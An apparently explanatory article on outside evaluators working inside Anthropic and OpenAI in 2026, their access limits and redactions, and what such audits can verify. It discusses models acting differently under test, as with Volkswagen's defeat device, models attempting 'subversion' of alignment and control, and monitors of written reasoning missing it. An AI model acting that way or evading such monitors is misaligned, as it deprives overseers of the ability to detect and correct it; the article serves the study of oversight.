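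An accountant is a closer comparison, since he can behave well when his employer is watching and badly when she isn't. She checks his references, requires a second signature on large payments and knows that the police can arrest him, but she doesn't verify his character. She also knows a lot about what people want and what usually tempts them. A dishonest accountant can rob a few firms at most, while a fault in a popular model is present in every copy and can affect millions of conversations in a day.

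A model is easier to check than an accountant in one respect, because a tester can put it in the same situation 1,000 times, changing one detail each time, with no memory of the earlier attempts carrying over.

Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected the conditions of the official laboratory test and reduced pollution properly only then. Researchers discovered the difference by measuring emissions on the road. Others later found the responsible instructions in the software. It was ordinary code that a specialist could read once she had it, so Volkswagen's secrecy had been the main obstacle. An auditor of GPT-4 could likewise compare its behaviour in tests and in real use, but if she suspected a similar trick, there would be no readable instructions for her to find.

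The comparisons support using a model whose alignment nobody has verified, provided that people limit what it can do and keep checking its work, much as an employer does with a new accountant. But the comparisons give no reason to think that trials can replace those limits.

### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised roughly the access that Casper's team had wanted. Dario Amodei pledged on 12 September that Anthropic would let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give outsiders "employee-like access" too. At least one team is now in place.

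Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving such access to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can demand redactions in narrow categories. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers.

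The exceptions include customer data, legally privileged material and the models' architecture, which OpenAI had refused to disclose for GPT-4. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies, but generally tries to share the architecture when the stakes justify it. Withholding the architecture probably does little to hinder METR when it assesses the models' behaviour.

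OpenAI named four evaluators a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Depending on the assessment, they may see copies of models saved during training, source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The table compares their work with METR's at Anthropic.

| Evaluator | Company | Subject | Some of the limits |
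|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No architecture, customer data or legal material |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Four months; free discussion only with approved staff |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
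| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results on internal models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The internals of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

Most of OpenAI's arrangements fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its staff, who were to start in early December, would not have access comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that no evaluator could read the company's internal messages. She also said that talking to employees helps evaluators discover what they have overlooked. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such assessments, that evaluators can ask to speak to other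 staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but notes that none of the assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. He quotes Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher who saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. Balesni asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public promise, and wrote that nobody had a good answer.

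Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the evaluators can examine. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the assessment's terms support the objection. Transluce has to ask OpenAI for any further access, and OpenAI can refuse. Transluce can at least publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and its full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

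Control over publication has been just as contentious. As late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to unnamed sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. One of Reuters' sources said the subject is difficult because what a company regards as a trade secret may be what an evaluator needs to judge a risk.

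METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a report from November, is an example. METR used unpublished data and staff interviews to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It stated its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. Ilya Sutskever had given much the same reasons for OpenAI's secrecy in 2023.

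McCandlish also said that the study was separate from the new programme. But it shows that outsiders who use the programme's results will often be unable to check the evidence themselves, and will have to trust METR instead of Anthropic. That is an improvement, since METR has less reason to flatter the company's models, but it still falls short of verification.

METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain what it meant, so in this case the insiders were not withholding a clear answer.

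Anthropic has compared its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. One difference is that a bank does not choose its examiners. Like Falcon's comparison with FINRA, this one also fits a company's records much better than its models.

Apollo Research's work at OpenAI shows how much an evaluator can learn from the records. Apollo's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer must be able to make about "subversion", meaning a model's attempts to undermine the methods its developers use to align and control it. The claims are that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests found no tendency towards it, that the model never attempted it during the company's internal use, and that people would detect the reasoning behind it.

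Access helps a great deal with the claims about training and internal use, because both concern the past and the company holds the records. But the records may be hard to interpret. For example, a reward for finishing a task can unintentionally reward getting around a restriction too. Evaluators with access can repeat and improve the tests, but they will still face the limits of all testing.

The claim about detection is the hardest to check. Evaluators can train a model to subvert its controls and see whether the company's monitors catch it, but this tests only the kinds of subversion they think of. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning can also miss subversion because that reasoning may not reflect what the network computes.

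Goodfire is the only one of OpenAI's four evaluators whose main task is to interpret the models' internals. It will use its interpretability tools to monitor training and trace the causes of unwanted behaviour. The tools may well find faults that tests would miss, but using them inside OpenAI won't make their explanations any more complete.

In an earlier investigation, after the attack on Hugging Face, three outside researchers, two of them from METR, spent six days at OpenAI. According to Mother Jones, they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand. With more days on site, the researchers could have read more of the material themselves. But Greenblatt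 also said that they lacked good ways to understand what AI systems are doing and aiming at when many of them work together, and OpenAI had none to give them.
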